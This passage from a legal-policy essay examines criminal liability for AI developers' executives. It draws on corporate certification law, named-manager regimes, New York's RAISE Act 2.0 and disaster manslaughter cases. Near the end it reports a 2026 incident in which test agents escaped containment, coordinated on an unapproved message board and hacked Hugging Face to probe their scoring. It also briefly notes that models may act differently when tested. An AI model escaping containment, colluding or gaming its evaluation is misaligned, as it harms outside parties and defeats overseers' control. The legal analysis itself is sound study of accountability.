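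The chief executive could have stopped the run with one message. A frontier developer may run thousands of small experiments, but very few runs would be large enough to need approval. Their number would be closer to Acme's 16 warehouses than to its 874 shops, so a court could reasonably expect the chief executive to have a system for checking them. Delegating the checks would be a poor defence if the regulator had already complained about an earlier run.

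**A board member** has only one vote and usually can't halt a training run alone, though the board as a whole can dismiss the chief executive. Even a united board may have less power in practice than its rules give it. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. A director who voted to start a run without approval could be guilty under a law like section 37 for consenting to the offence. A director who voted against the run would have a good defence. So would one who never heard of it, unless the board had ignored warnings that should have made it ask.

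If **the head of safety** can advise against the run but not veto it, the American "powerless" defence should succeed, especially if the company's own rules show who makes the final decision. The head of safety would be at greater risk of conviction for failing to do something within their power. If the chief executive had asked for a procedure to check approvals and the head of safety never wrote one, *Armour v Skeen* suggests a British court could convict.

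**The engineer** started the run, so prosecutors could charge them without any doctrine about officers. If the offence were one of strict liability, the engineer could be guilty even after being told that the approval had arrived. An AI law should make an exception for engineers in that position. The Clean Air Act largely protects employees who carry out their normal work on the employer's orders, unless the violation was knowing and wilful. HSE takes a similar approach to prosecuting ordinary employees. It says that a badly trained machine operator who removes a safety guard might have acted reasonably if everybody at the company does the same.

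**An outside evaluator** who tests models for the company is not one of its officers and normally has no authority over its training runs. However, section 36 of the same British Act applies to anyone whose "act or default" leads somebody else to break the law. Under a similar rule, an evaluator who carelessly told the company that a run was too small to need approval might be liable. If their contract let them block the run, they would also have to explain why they hadn't.

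### The safety officer as designated defendant

A company could try to protect its chief executive by making the head of safety formally responsible for compliance. This would be a weak legal defence in the United States, since Park was convicted even though he had put named people in charge of sanitation. But it might still influence whom prosecutors charge. The head of safety would have written the risk assessments and received the test results, leaving plenty of evidence of what they knew, while the chief executive might have discussed the same risks only in conversation.

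HSE similarly warns its inspectors that it may be easier to find evidence against lower-level managers, because they are closer to the daily work. It tells inspectors to pursue more senior people anyway if they were responsible for the main failures. This is good guidance, but it depends on prosecutors following it when they have a strong case against the head of safety and a weaker one against the chief executive.

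Fear of prosecution can also make safety worse. HSE notes that badly judged prosecutions could lead directors and senior managers to refuse explicit responsibility for safety. At an AI developer, the best candidates might turn the job down, or the company might split it among several people so that nobody was clearly in charge. Splitting the job could even shield those people from prosecution, because HSE advises that enforcement would probably be best aimed at the company where several managers controlled a risk and nobody had allocated it to any of them.

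Ireland's 2005 workplace safety act deals with part of this problem by changing what prosecutors have to prove. If they show that a company broke safety law and that the accused was a director or had significant influence over its management, the court presumes that the accused was at fault unless the evidence shows otherwise. Congress could not easily copy this, because the US Constitution requires prosecutors to prove every element of a crime.

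An AI law could instead tie responsibility to power by requiring the company to give whoever it names as responsible for safety written authority to halt a training run or a release. If the company gave nobody that authority, the chief executive would remain responsible. An officer who ordered a halt and was overruled would have a complete defence if they promptly told the regulator. The company would have a reason to give its head of safety a real veto, and the chief executive would have to override it openly.

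## Named managers and signed certificates in finance

Giving the head of safety the power to stop a release makes it clear who should have acted, but prosecutors may still have to prove what that person knew. Financial law tackles this problem partly through certification, in which a named officer signs a statement that a filing is true or that the company followed a rule. If the officer knew the statement was false, prosecutors can charge the officer for signing it without having to work out which of the company's many mistakes caused the harm.

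Suppose our engineer skips a required test. A colleague copies the previous model's result into the report, a manager approves it without reading it closely, and the company sends it to the regulator. Everyone involved can blame somebody else. Now suppose the chief executive must sign a statement that the company ran every required test on the new model. Prosecutors could use the logs to show that the statement is false, but they would still have to prove that the chief executive knew, which would be impossible if the staff had hidden the missing test. Even so, the chief executive could no longer claim that testing was someone else's business, and would have a strong reason to ask about it before signing.

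### What American executives sign

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The Act applies to companies that file financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. Their chief executives and chief financial officers must sign two overlapping certificates, one under section 302 and one under section 906.

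The section 302 certificate is largely about how carefully the officer has checked. The U.S. Code's *Corporate responsibility for financial reports* requires the officer to state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue or misleading statement of a material fact, meaning one that would matter to an investor. The officers also take responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud. They must state that they have recently evaluated those controls and told the auditors about any serious weaknesses, so an executive can't honestly sign without some way of learning about problems.

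Section 906 is shorter and has its own prison sentences, which the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets out:

| | Section 302 | Section 906 |
|---|---|---|
| What the officer certifies | The report is accurate as far as the officer knows, and the officer has checked the company's controls | The report "fully complies" with the reporting law and fairly presents the company's finances |
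| Usual consequence of a false certificate | A civil case brought by the SEC | Prosecution |
| Maximum for knowing falsity | No separate criminal penalty in the section | 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine |
| Maximum for wilful falsity | No separate criminal penalty in the section | 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine |

Both section 906 offences require the officer to know that the report breaks the rules. Congress doubled the prison term for "willfully" certifying such a report but did not define the word, which usually means that the signer also knows that signing is illegal. A finance chief who knows that the sales figures are inflated, but thinks the certificate is routine paperwork, might be guilty only of the 10-year offence. If a lawyer had warned the same person that signing would be a crime, prosecutors could seek 20 years.

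In practice the difference is small, because hardly anyone who knowingly signs a false certificate thinks that doing so is legal. The main effect of the distinction may be to give prosecutors something to bargain with. An AI law could have just one offence, or could keep the longer sentence for something jurors can recognise more easily, such as lying to hide a known danger.

Section 906's penalties apply only to people who certify, although its official heading refers to "failure" to certify. An executive who suspects fraud can therefore refuse to sign without violating section 906. The company would then have to file an incomplete report, and the SEC would want to know why. A refusal would be an equally useful warning to an AI regulator, so an AI law should not punish it.

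### The Scrushy trial

Richard Scrushy founded HealthSouth, an Alabama company that ran rehabilitation hospitals, and was the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley. Prosecutors said HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. At his trial in 2005, five former chief financial officers who had pleaded guilty testified against him, and jurors heard recordings that one of them had secretly made for the FBI. Scrushy's lawyers argued that the finance officers had run the fraud without him and were lying to get shorter sentences. The jury acquitted him of all 36 charges, including false certification.

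Scrushy's signature did not help prosecutors much, because the dispute was over what he knew. Three months earlier, another jury had convicted Bernard Ebbers, WorldCom's former chief executive, who also claimed he hadn't known about his company's false accounts. Ebbers had resigned before Sarbanes-Oxley passed, so he never signed one of its certificates.

The certificate seems to have had more effect on Weston Smith, one of HealthSouth's finance officers. Smith testified that in August 2002 he at first refused to sign the company's report because of the new law. He eventually signed, but went to prosecutors the following March. A judge later sentenced him to 27 months in prison, which is a poor reward for exposing a fraud. An AI law could offer a lighter sentence, or none, to an officer who corrects a false certificate before the regulator finds out.

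In 2009 an Alabama judge hearing a shareholders' lawsuit found Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. The shareholders had to meet only the civil standard of proof. Scrushy did go to prison, but for bribery in a case unrelated to HealthSouth's accounts.

Prosecutors have rarely used section 906 since then. No chief executive of a large American bank was convicted under it after the 2008 financial crisis. One reason is that it adds little to the charges prosecutors already have. Securities fraud carries up to 25 years in prison under the U.S. Code, and evidence that an executive knowingly signed false accounts will often also help prove fraud. Jurors may also care more about investors losing their savings than about a false certificate.

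An AI developer could mislead a safety regulator without defrauding anyone, so a certification offence might be more useful for AI than for finance. The rarity of prosecutions doesn't show that section 906 has failed, since it may have made some executives more careful. Studies of deterrence are better evidence of this than the number of trials.

### Britain's named managers

After the 2008 crisis, British regulators struggled to hold senior bankers responsible, partly because it was unclear who had been in charge of what. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, makes banks settle this in advance. Most other financial firms joined in stages by the end of 2019. It works as follows:

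1. A regulator has to approve a person before they take a senior job.
2. The firm files a **statement of responsibilities** for each senior manager, saying what that person is in charge of. Banks also have to keep a map showing how these responsibilities fit together.
3. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for that area. It has to show that the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

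Parliament originally required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, much as the Irish workplace safety law does, but it moved the burden of proof to the regulator before the regime started. Regulators can fine, suspend or ban a manager who fails to take reasonable steps, but the manager cannot be sent to prison for it.

Few senior managers have been penalised under the regime. The best-known cases involve two people:

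| Manager | What the regulators objected to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays | Tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower | £642,430 fine in 2018 |
| Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of TSB | Did not make sure that a supplier was ready for the bank's move to a new computer system, which then failed | £81,620 fine in 2023 |
| Jes Staley again | Approved a letter that misled the regulator about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein | Ban and a £1.1 million fine, after a tribunal ruling in 2025 |

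Abarca's case is the most relevant to AI developers. TSB's supplier had given assurances that it was ready, and the regulator thought he should have examined them more critically. An AI executive who relies on an outside evaluator's assurance that a model passed its tests could be in much the same position.

Staley's second case and Scrushy's both concerned misleading statements that a chief executive had approved. In Staley's case, the British regulator had to prove only recklessness, and only on the balance of probabilities. It could end his career in finance but could not imprison him. A likely ban may worry many executives more than a 20-year sentence that prosecutors almost never seek.

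In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed simplifying the regime to halve the burden on firms. Among other changes, fewer jobs would need advance approval, but a named person would still be responsible for each area. The bureaucracy would be less of a problem in frontier AI because there are few developers. Each could file a few pages naming who is in charge of training runs, safety tests, the security of model weights and incident reports. A regulator could then spot gaps, such as a developer that had put nobody in charge of models it uses only internally.

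### The crime of causing a bank to fail

The same British reforms created a crime that does carry a prison sentence. Under section 36 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, a senior manager of a bank can get up to seven years if prosecutors prove that:

1. the manager took or agreed to a decision about how the bank did business, or failed to take steps that could have prevented it;
2. the manager was aware that carrying out the decision might cause the bank to fail;
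3. the manager's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position;
4. carrying out the decision did cause the bank to fail.

No prosecution under section 36 has become public. The offence does not cover decisions taken before March 2016, so prosecutors cannot use it against bankers for the 2008 crisis, and few British banks have failed since. If a bank did fail, prosecutors would have to trace the failure to a particular decision, but banks usually fail after years of bad lending, often combined with falling markets and a loss of confidence among depositors.

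An AI version of the banking offence might criminalise decisions that cause a disaster. In one respect, awareness of the risk would be easier to prove than in banking, because the heads of several leading developers signed a public statement in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. Their lawyers would reply that a general worry about AI is different from knowing that a particular release is dangerous. It would also be hard to prove that a manager's conduct fell far below the standard of care, because AI has no settled standard.

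### The Online Safety Act

The nearest example in technology is Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, which regulates social media, search engines and other online services. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act, which can make senior managers criminally liable in two main ways.

The first concerns information that Ofcom can demand from a company. Ofcom can also require the company to name a senior manager who will make sure it complies. If the company then commits a crime, such as knowingly giving false information or destroying documents, a named manager who failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it is also guilty. The most serious of these offences carry up to two years in prison.

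The other concerns **children's safety**. The Act imposes broad duties to protect children, but breaking one is not in itself a crime. Ofcom has to investigate first and can then order the company to take specific steps. Ignoring some of these orders without a reasonable excuse is a crime. A senior officer who consented to the offence, connived at it or neglected to prevent it can also go to prison for up to two years. The government added this offence after a rebellion by its own MPs in January 2023.

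An AI law could enforce a duty to do adequate testing in the same way. But a developer could release several models before an investigation ended, so an AI regulator would also need the power to issue temporary orders.

Foreign companies are harder to punish. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its demands for information, and the site's lawyers said it would not pay. A manager who lives in America and never visits Britain has little to fear from a British prosecutor. But several frontier developers have large offices in London, so their managers would find it harder to ignore an order.

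### Lying to a federal agency

American prosecutors can charge someone with lying to the government even if that person signed no certificate. The general false-statement law, which they used after the near-accident at Davis-Besse, covers anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement, or conceals a material fact by a trick or scheme, in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The statement doesn't have to be under oath or in writing, and it can be material even if nobody believed it, as long as it was capable of influencing the agency. The maximum sentence is normally five years.

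Prosecutors often find it easier to prove that someone lied than to prove what the lie was meant to hide. In 2004 a judge threw out the securities fraud charge against Martha Stewart, the television presenter and businesswoman, but a jury convicted her of offences that included lying to investigators about why she had sold some shares. She spent five months in prison.

A certificate is still useful because it requires a particular person to make a statement. If a compliance officer sends the regulator a false report, the chief executive may have said nothing, and prosecutors would have to prove that the chief executive helped or conspired with the compliance officer. If the chief executive had to sign the report, prosecutors could point to the chief executive's own statement.

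The wording has to be precise, however. *Bronston v. United States* (1973) concerned a film producer who was asked at a bankruptcy hearing whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one, and didn't mention that he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because his answer was literally true, and said the questioner should have pressed him. An AI executive could similarly certify that "we tested the model for hacking ability" when the company had tested only an early version.

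The federal law also doesn't cover statements made only to a state regulator or to the public. New York's false-filing felony could cover some lies to the state's own regulator. Knowingly filing a false document there is a misdemeanour even without intent to defraud, with a maximum sentence of just under a year in jail.

### What an AI officer could truthfully sign

A certificate for a new AI model should cover facts that an inspector can check. It might read:

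1. *We ran every test in the attached list on the version of the model that we released.*
2. *We have given the regulator the results of every run of those tests, including runs that failed or that we stopped early.*
3. *We followed our published safety policy while developing and releasing this model, except where the attached list says otherwise.*
4. *I asked the people in charge of testing, security and release whether these statements are true. Their signed answers are attached, including any objections to the release.*

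The fourth statement would make it harder for a chief executive to avoid bad news. Suppose our engineer skipped a test and wrote "not run" in the answer. If the chief executive signed anyway, the attached answer would contradict the certificate. If the engineer instead wrote "passed", the engineer would have lied, and the chief executive should be innocent unless they had some other warning.

Many companies already collect internal certificates like these before their executives certify financial reports under Sarbanes-Oxley. Executives could use them to shift blame onto their staff, so regulators should check whether staff had enough time and computing power to run the tests, and whether anyone pressured them to sign.

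Each statement also needs wording that closes off the obvious ways to cheat:

| What the officer certifies | How an inspector could check | How a company might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| The company ran the tests | Compare the tested files with the released ones | Test a safer version of the model |
| It reported every result | Compare the report with the computer logs | Run the tests privately first and record only the best attempt |
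| It followed its safety policy | Compare each promise with dated records | Write a policy too vague to break |
| The model is safe | No reliable method exists | Sign and hope |

Requiring an officer to certify that a model is safe would be a mistake. Nobody can test every way in which millions of people might use a model, and it may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. If signing a false certificate were a crime only when the officer knew the model was unsafe, prosecutors could almost never prove it. If the crime required no guilty mind, a careful officer could go to prison because of an unforeseeable flaw. Sensible people would refuse to sign, which might leave the job to those who worry least about the risks.

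An officer could instead certify that they believe the model is safe enough to release. In *Omnicare* (2015), a civil case about statements to investors, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the speaker omits important facts about its basis. A statement of belief would therefore be useful mainly if the officer had to attach the evidence for it and the strongest evidence against it.

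Certifying "due care" would be almost as bad as certifying safety. The statement of legislative intent in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* calls for developers to take due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This is a reasonable goal for a law, but two honest experts could disagree about whether a developer had met it.

### The certificate in RAISE Act 2.0

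New York may soon consider requiring a certificate from AI developers. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced RAISE Act 2.0 in late October 2026. *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that the bill would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years. It would also require a senior officer to certify filings, according to the business news site PYMNTS. At the start of November the bill was in the Senate Rules Committee, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*.

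The penalties described in press reports apply to companies and can reach $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. PYMNTS calculates that a repeat violation could cost $90 million over 30 days. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop dangerous activities. None of these reports mentions prison for an officer who signs a false certificate, but New York's existing laws on false filings could apply.

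How much the certificate achieves will depend on what the officer has to certify. Some filings would suit it better than others:

- **Model reports and safety frameworks.** Under the existing Act, developers have to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and large developers also need a public safety framework. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the framework has to cover risk assessments, outside evaluation and the security of model weights, among other subjects. An officer could certify that the company did what these documents describe.
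- **Incident reports.** The existing Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours in some cases. An officer could certify that the report includes everything the company knows so far, but probably not what caused the incident. The law should let the company correct an early report without treating the first version as a lie.
- **Automated research.** RAISE Act 2.0 would require quarterly reports on how much of a developer's AI research is automated. Nobody has an agreed way to measure this. Should an AI agent that writes most of the code for an experiment count if a person chose the experiment? An officer could certify that the company used a stated method and reported the result accurately, provided that the regulator had chosen the method.
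- **Increases in risk.** The bill would also require developers to report significant increases in risk within 72 hours. An officer could certify a change in a test score, but whether the change is "significant" is a matter of judgement unless the regulator sets a number.

Someone also has to check the certificates, and RAISE Act 2.0 would require state-licensed examiners to assess developers' safety practices. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Fox-Sowell that regulators and the public now depend largely on what companies choose to disclose and on employees who speak up and sometimes lose their careers for it. He said outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face incident had only limited access and a few days. An examiner with so little access and time could miss a deleted test run.

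A separate bill on the New York State Senate website defines a "third party verifier" as someone a large developer hires to check that it follows its own framework. The verifier could not be an affiliate of the developer, but the developer would still choose it. Enron's auditor was also a separate company, and it approved false accounts while earning large fees from Enron. A state licence would help only if New York were willing to revoke it when a verifier missed obvious problems.

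The office that implements New York's RAISE Act is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which already requires banks and insurers to file an annual cybersecurity statement signed by their highest-ranking executive and their head of information security. The signers either certify that the company materially complied with the rules or admit that it didn't and say when it will fix the problems. RAISE Act 2.0 should include the same choice, because an officer who can only certify compliance has a reason to sign even when something is wrong.

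The department has been more cautious about prosecution. In 2015 it proposed a certificate for banks' systems for detecting money laundering and warned that officers who signed false certificates could face criminal penalties. Banks objected, and the department removed the warning from the final rule in 2016. AI developers would probably object just as strongly to a new crime in RAISE Act 2.0. Its sponsors could answer many of their objections by limiting the crime to officers who signed a specific factual statement that they knew was false.

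## Crimes of causing harm, and harm done by an AI agent

Signing a false certificate can be a crime even if nobody gets hurt. But after a disaster, the public usually wants someone to answer for the deaths, so prosecutors turn to result offences such as manslaughter. They often lose these cases when a disaster has several causes. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Prosecution is even harder when an agent causes harm by doing something nobody told it to do.

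### Why these prosecutions fail

Suppose our engineer skips a required test, and a hospital uses the released model to check drug doses. The model misses an overdose and a patient dies. To convict the engineer of manslaughter, prosecutors would normally have to prove that:

1. the patient would have lived if the engineer had run the test;
2. a reasonable engineer would have foreseen that skipping it could lead to a death;
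3. nothing that happened in between, such as a nurse switching off an alarm, was so unexpected that it became the real cause;
4. the engineer's carelessness was much worse than the kind that loses a civil lawsuit.

It is hard to prove that the test would have saved the patient. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man died after taking several drugs, including heroin that Marcus Burrage had sold him. Medical experts said the heroin had contributed to the death but could not say that the man would have lived without it. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough to trigger the 20-year minimum sentence that federal drug law set when a death resulted from the sale.

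Large organisations add another difficulty, because each person may know only some of the relevant facts. For example, the person who designed a test might know why it matters, an engineer might know that nobody ran it, and the sales team might know that a hospital will rely on the model to check drug doses, but nobody knows all three facts.

In March 1987 the British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain had no warning light to show they were open. Prosecutors charged the operator, P&O European Ferries, with manslaughter, but the judge stopped the trial in 1990 because they could not show that any one sufficiently senior person was guilty.

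Some American judges have let jurors add together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), some of a bank's staff knew about a customer's large cash withdrawals and others knew that the law required a report. An appeals court allowed the jury to treat the bank as knowing both facts. This approach could help prosecutors convict a company that develops AI, but it would not help them imprison anyone, since no individual would have the combined knowledge.

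### Fukushima: a warning that experts disputed

An earthquake on 11 March 2011 sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The water cut off the power needed to cool the reactors, and hydrogen explosions followed. The criminal case concerned 13 people injured in the explosions and 44 who died because of the evacuation, many of them hospital patients.

Prosecutors decided not to charge anyone from the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric. Japan lets a panel of citizens overrule such a decision, and CNIC's *News Watch* reports that the panel voted twice to prosecute three former executives. Court-appointed lawyers then brought the case. Trial judges acquitted all three men in 2019, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. The former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, died in October 2024. In March 2025 Japan's highest court upheld the acquittals of the other two, Ichiro Takekuro and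 Sakae Muto (The Japan Times, 2025).

The executives had received a warning. In 2002 a government research body said that a large tsunami-causing earthquake could strike anywhere along a long stretch of seabed off Japan's east coast, and put the chance of one within 30 years at about 20%. In 2008 an affiliate of Tokyo Electric used that assessment to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, where the main buildings stood on ground 10 metres high. Before building any defences, the company asked a civil engineering society to study the assessment.

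The Supreme Court of Japan (2025) nevertheless found no error in the acquittals. The lawyers bringing the case had not proved that a sea wall or other works would have been finished in time, so the only precaution left was shutting the plant down. The lower courts had reasoned that such a drastic step required a correspondingly strong warning. The research body had rated its assessment's reliability as fairly low, and regulators and local governments had not fully adopted the assessment. The judges concluded that the assessment would not have alerted the executives to a realistic possibility of a tsunami that high.

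The criminal law scholar Masahide Maeda (2025), in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, considered the result predictable from earlier Japanese negligence cases. The civil case also failed, despite its lower standard of proof. Shareholders won damages from former executives in 2022 but lost on appeal, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). Nuclear Engineering International reports that the appeal judge also called the tsunami "not foreseeable".

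The Japanese reasoning would greatly help an AI executive's defence. Halting a training run or withdrawing a popular model is comparable to shutting down a power station, and experts disagree about AI risks at least as much as seismologists disagreed about the seabed. An executive who ignored one alarming forecast could point to several reassuring ones. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if they identified an easy precaution that the executive should have taken, such as limiting an agent's access to the internet, but they would have to prove that it would have prevented the harm.

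Justice Kusano, who agreed with the acquittals, suggested a more promising charge. Tokyo Electric did not give the government its 2008 estimate until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. He reasoned that if it had reported promptly, the government might have ordered it to protect the plant. The reactors had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months and could not have restarted without the new defences, so they might all have been off when the wave came. He admitted that the government might not have acted quickly. But reporting an estimate takes almost no effort, so a court could demand it on much weaker evidence of danger than it would need to demand a shutdown.

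### Air France 447: earlier incidents and missing training

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. According to the investigators' account, summarised in DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026), ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew reacted wrongly to the inconsistent readings. The plane stalled, and the crew failed to recover it.

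French judges have disagreed over whether Airbus and Air France were criminally responsible for the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but an appeals court ordered a trial. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies. It found some careless errors but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) reversed the acquittals on 21 May 2026, convicting both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fining each the maximum of €225,000.

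The appeal judges listed specific failures in Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026). Airbus had:

- not programmed the cockpit display to explain the fault to the crew;
- not introduced a stall-recovery procedure that, in the judges' view, would have let the crew respond correctly;
- rated the sensor failure "major" rather than "dangerous", a rating that would have allowed the grounding of the aircraft;
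- delayed telling airlines what it knew.

Air France had not trained its pilots adequately for this failure and had not learned enough from the similar icing incidents its crews reported in 2008 and 2009.

The judges found that each fault had contributed to the deaths in an "indirect but certain" way. They rejected the defence that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the crash, because the companies should have prepared pilots for exactly this emergency. The pilots' poor response was therefore a result of the companies' negligence, not an independent cause. A court might likewise reject a developer's defence that a user or outside evaluator should have caught a fault, if the developer had withheld the information they needed.

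The convictions may be overturned, as both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, which reviews points of law and does not retry the facts. Airbus points out in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the judgment contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' submissions at the first trial.

### The Camp Fire: 84 guilty pleas and nobody in prison

On 8 November 2018 a nearly century-old metal hook broke on a Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) transmission tower in northern California. The live line it had held started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. Prosecutors left out the remaining death because they could not prove that the company had caused it, according to KPBS's *Profits Over Safety* (2020).

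PG&E had repeated warnings before the fire. KPBS reports that in 2007 a PG&E engineer asked for $800,000 to replace a section of the line, describing a failure as "imminent". Managers allocated $200,000, then cancelled the work in 2009. When a tower on the same line collapsed in 2012 and pulled down four more, an engineer recommended inspecting the other towers, but nobody did. At the time of the fire, PG&E was also on probation for crimes connected with a 2010 gas explosion that killed eight people.

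A judge fined the company about $3.5 million, and KQED's *PG&E Pleads Guilty to 84 Counts of Manslaughter in Camp Fire* notes that no executives faced charges. In California, an officer is guilty of a negligent killing only if they personally knew about the failures behind it. Managers had made many of the important decisions decades earlier, often by committee, and it would have been almost impossible to show that someone deciding on maintenance in 1995 knew they were risking a catastrophic fire in 2018. One division maintained the towers and another the lines, and each assumed the other was looking after the hooks.

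A similar failure could easily happen at an AI developer. The research and product teams may each assume that the other tests how a model behaves once customers connect it to their own software.

### What separated the convictions from the acquittals

| | Fukushima | Air France 447 | Camp Fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accused | Three executives | Two companies | One company |
| Main warning | A disputed forecast | Repeated sensor failures | Old equipment and earlier failures on the same line |
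| Precaution at issue | Shutting down a nuclear plant | Better information and training | Inspecting and replacing worn parts |
| Result | Acquittals upheld; one defendant died before the final ruling | Acquittals, then convictions now under challenge | Guilty pleas |

In these cases, courts convicted companies and acquitted people. French law is deliberately tougher on companies. Since a reform in 2000, a person who only indirectly causes a death is guilty only if their fault was deliberate or particularly serious, but ordinary negligence is still enough to convict a company. In California, prosecutors could hold PG&E responsible for a century of neglect that no single employee had overseen.

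The warnings were also stronger in the cases that ended in convictions. Pilots had already lost their airspeed readings in flight, and towers had already fallen, whereas Tokyo Electric had a calculation based on an assumption that many experts doubted. Blaming a company for failing to train pilots or replace a hook is also much easier than blaming executives for not switching off a power station.

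Three cases are too few to establish a rule, though, and PG&E pleaded guilty, so no jury tested the evidence against it. Two French courts reached opposite conclusions about the same crash, mainly because they disagreed about causation. An AI developer deciding whether to plead guilty could not predict the outcome with much confidence.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Some of them escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

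In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring system worked, not to steal the answers.

A person who did the same would very probably have committed a crime. An AI agent cannot be a defendant under current law, because it is not a legal person. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, describes three ways around this that the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy had proposed:

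- **Treat the AI as an innocent agent.** The programmer or user who directed it is guilty, like someone who orders a dog to attack.
- **Look for a natural and probable consequence.** The programmer or user is guilty if they knew that a crime was the likely result of what they were doing.
- **Hold the AI itself liable.** This might work on paper for strict liability offences such as speeding, but it raises the question of who or what a court would punish.

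Only the first fits easily within existing hacking law. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, so whether anyone at OpenAI could be guilty depends heavily on what they knew and intended.

If an employee had intentionally sent the agents to break into Hugging Face, the case would be simple, because federal law treats someone who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had done it themselves. But METR's account suggests that the agents broke in because they were trying to understand the scoring system, rather than because an employee told them to. The staff did intend the agents to hack the targets inside the test, but they had permission to attack those.

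**Wilful blindness** could take the place of knowledge. A wilfully blind person believes that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. The Supreme Court set out this definition in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil case about a company that copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. If a supervisor at OpenAI had seen alerts suggesting that the agents were attacking a real company, and had muted them so that the test could finish, jurors could find that the supervisor knew about the attack. Prosecutors would still have to persuade them that failing to stop the test amounted to intentionally accessing Hugging Face's computers. A supervisor who restarted a halted test would be much easier to convict.

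OpenAI took about a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents. This delay suggests poor monitoring, but it does not show that anyone was avoiding the truth.

"Reckless" seems the most natural description of a manager who knew that the containment might fail and ran the test anyway. But the Act's offence of recklessly causing damage applies only to someone who intentionally accessed the computer. British law has a similar gap, because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires the accused to know that the access is unauthorised. If the agents had disabled a hospital's computers and patients had died, the manager's recklessness could have supported a manslaughter charge. The same decision could therefore lead to a long prison sentence or to no charge at all, depending on which computers the agents happened to reach.

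Negligence is not enough for a hacking conviction in either country. Hugging Face could sue for its losses, and a regulator could impose a civil penalty if a suitable rule existed.

OpenAI would probably not be convicted either. American courts hold a company liable for its employees' crimes, and an AI agent is not an employee. English courts now look for a senior manager who committed the offence. If no human is guilty, prosecutors have no crime to attribute to the company under either rule. On the facts made public, probably no one committed a crime in the break-in.

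Neither the user nor the developer can predict what an AI agent will do, and the law does not treat the agent as having a mind. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, calls this a "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. Krook suggests strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or create systemic risks. A narrower solution would be a conduct offence of knowingly or recklessly testing an agent's hacking ability without the required containment. Prosecutors could then charge the manager for running an unsafe test without having to establish who "accessed" Hugging Face.

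The best-known official inquiries are not criminal. Senator Hawley opened a Senate investigation of OpenAI over the break-in in September. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI developers, but Axios reports that that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. Neither a senator nor the FTC can bring criminal charges, though both can pass evidence to the Department of Justice.

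### The next escape will be easier to foresee

OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably argue that nobody expected hundreds of agents to organise an attack on another company. That argument gets weaker with each new incident:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
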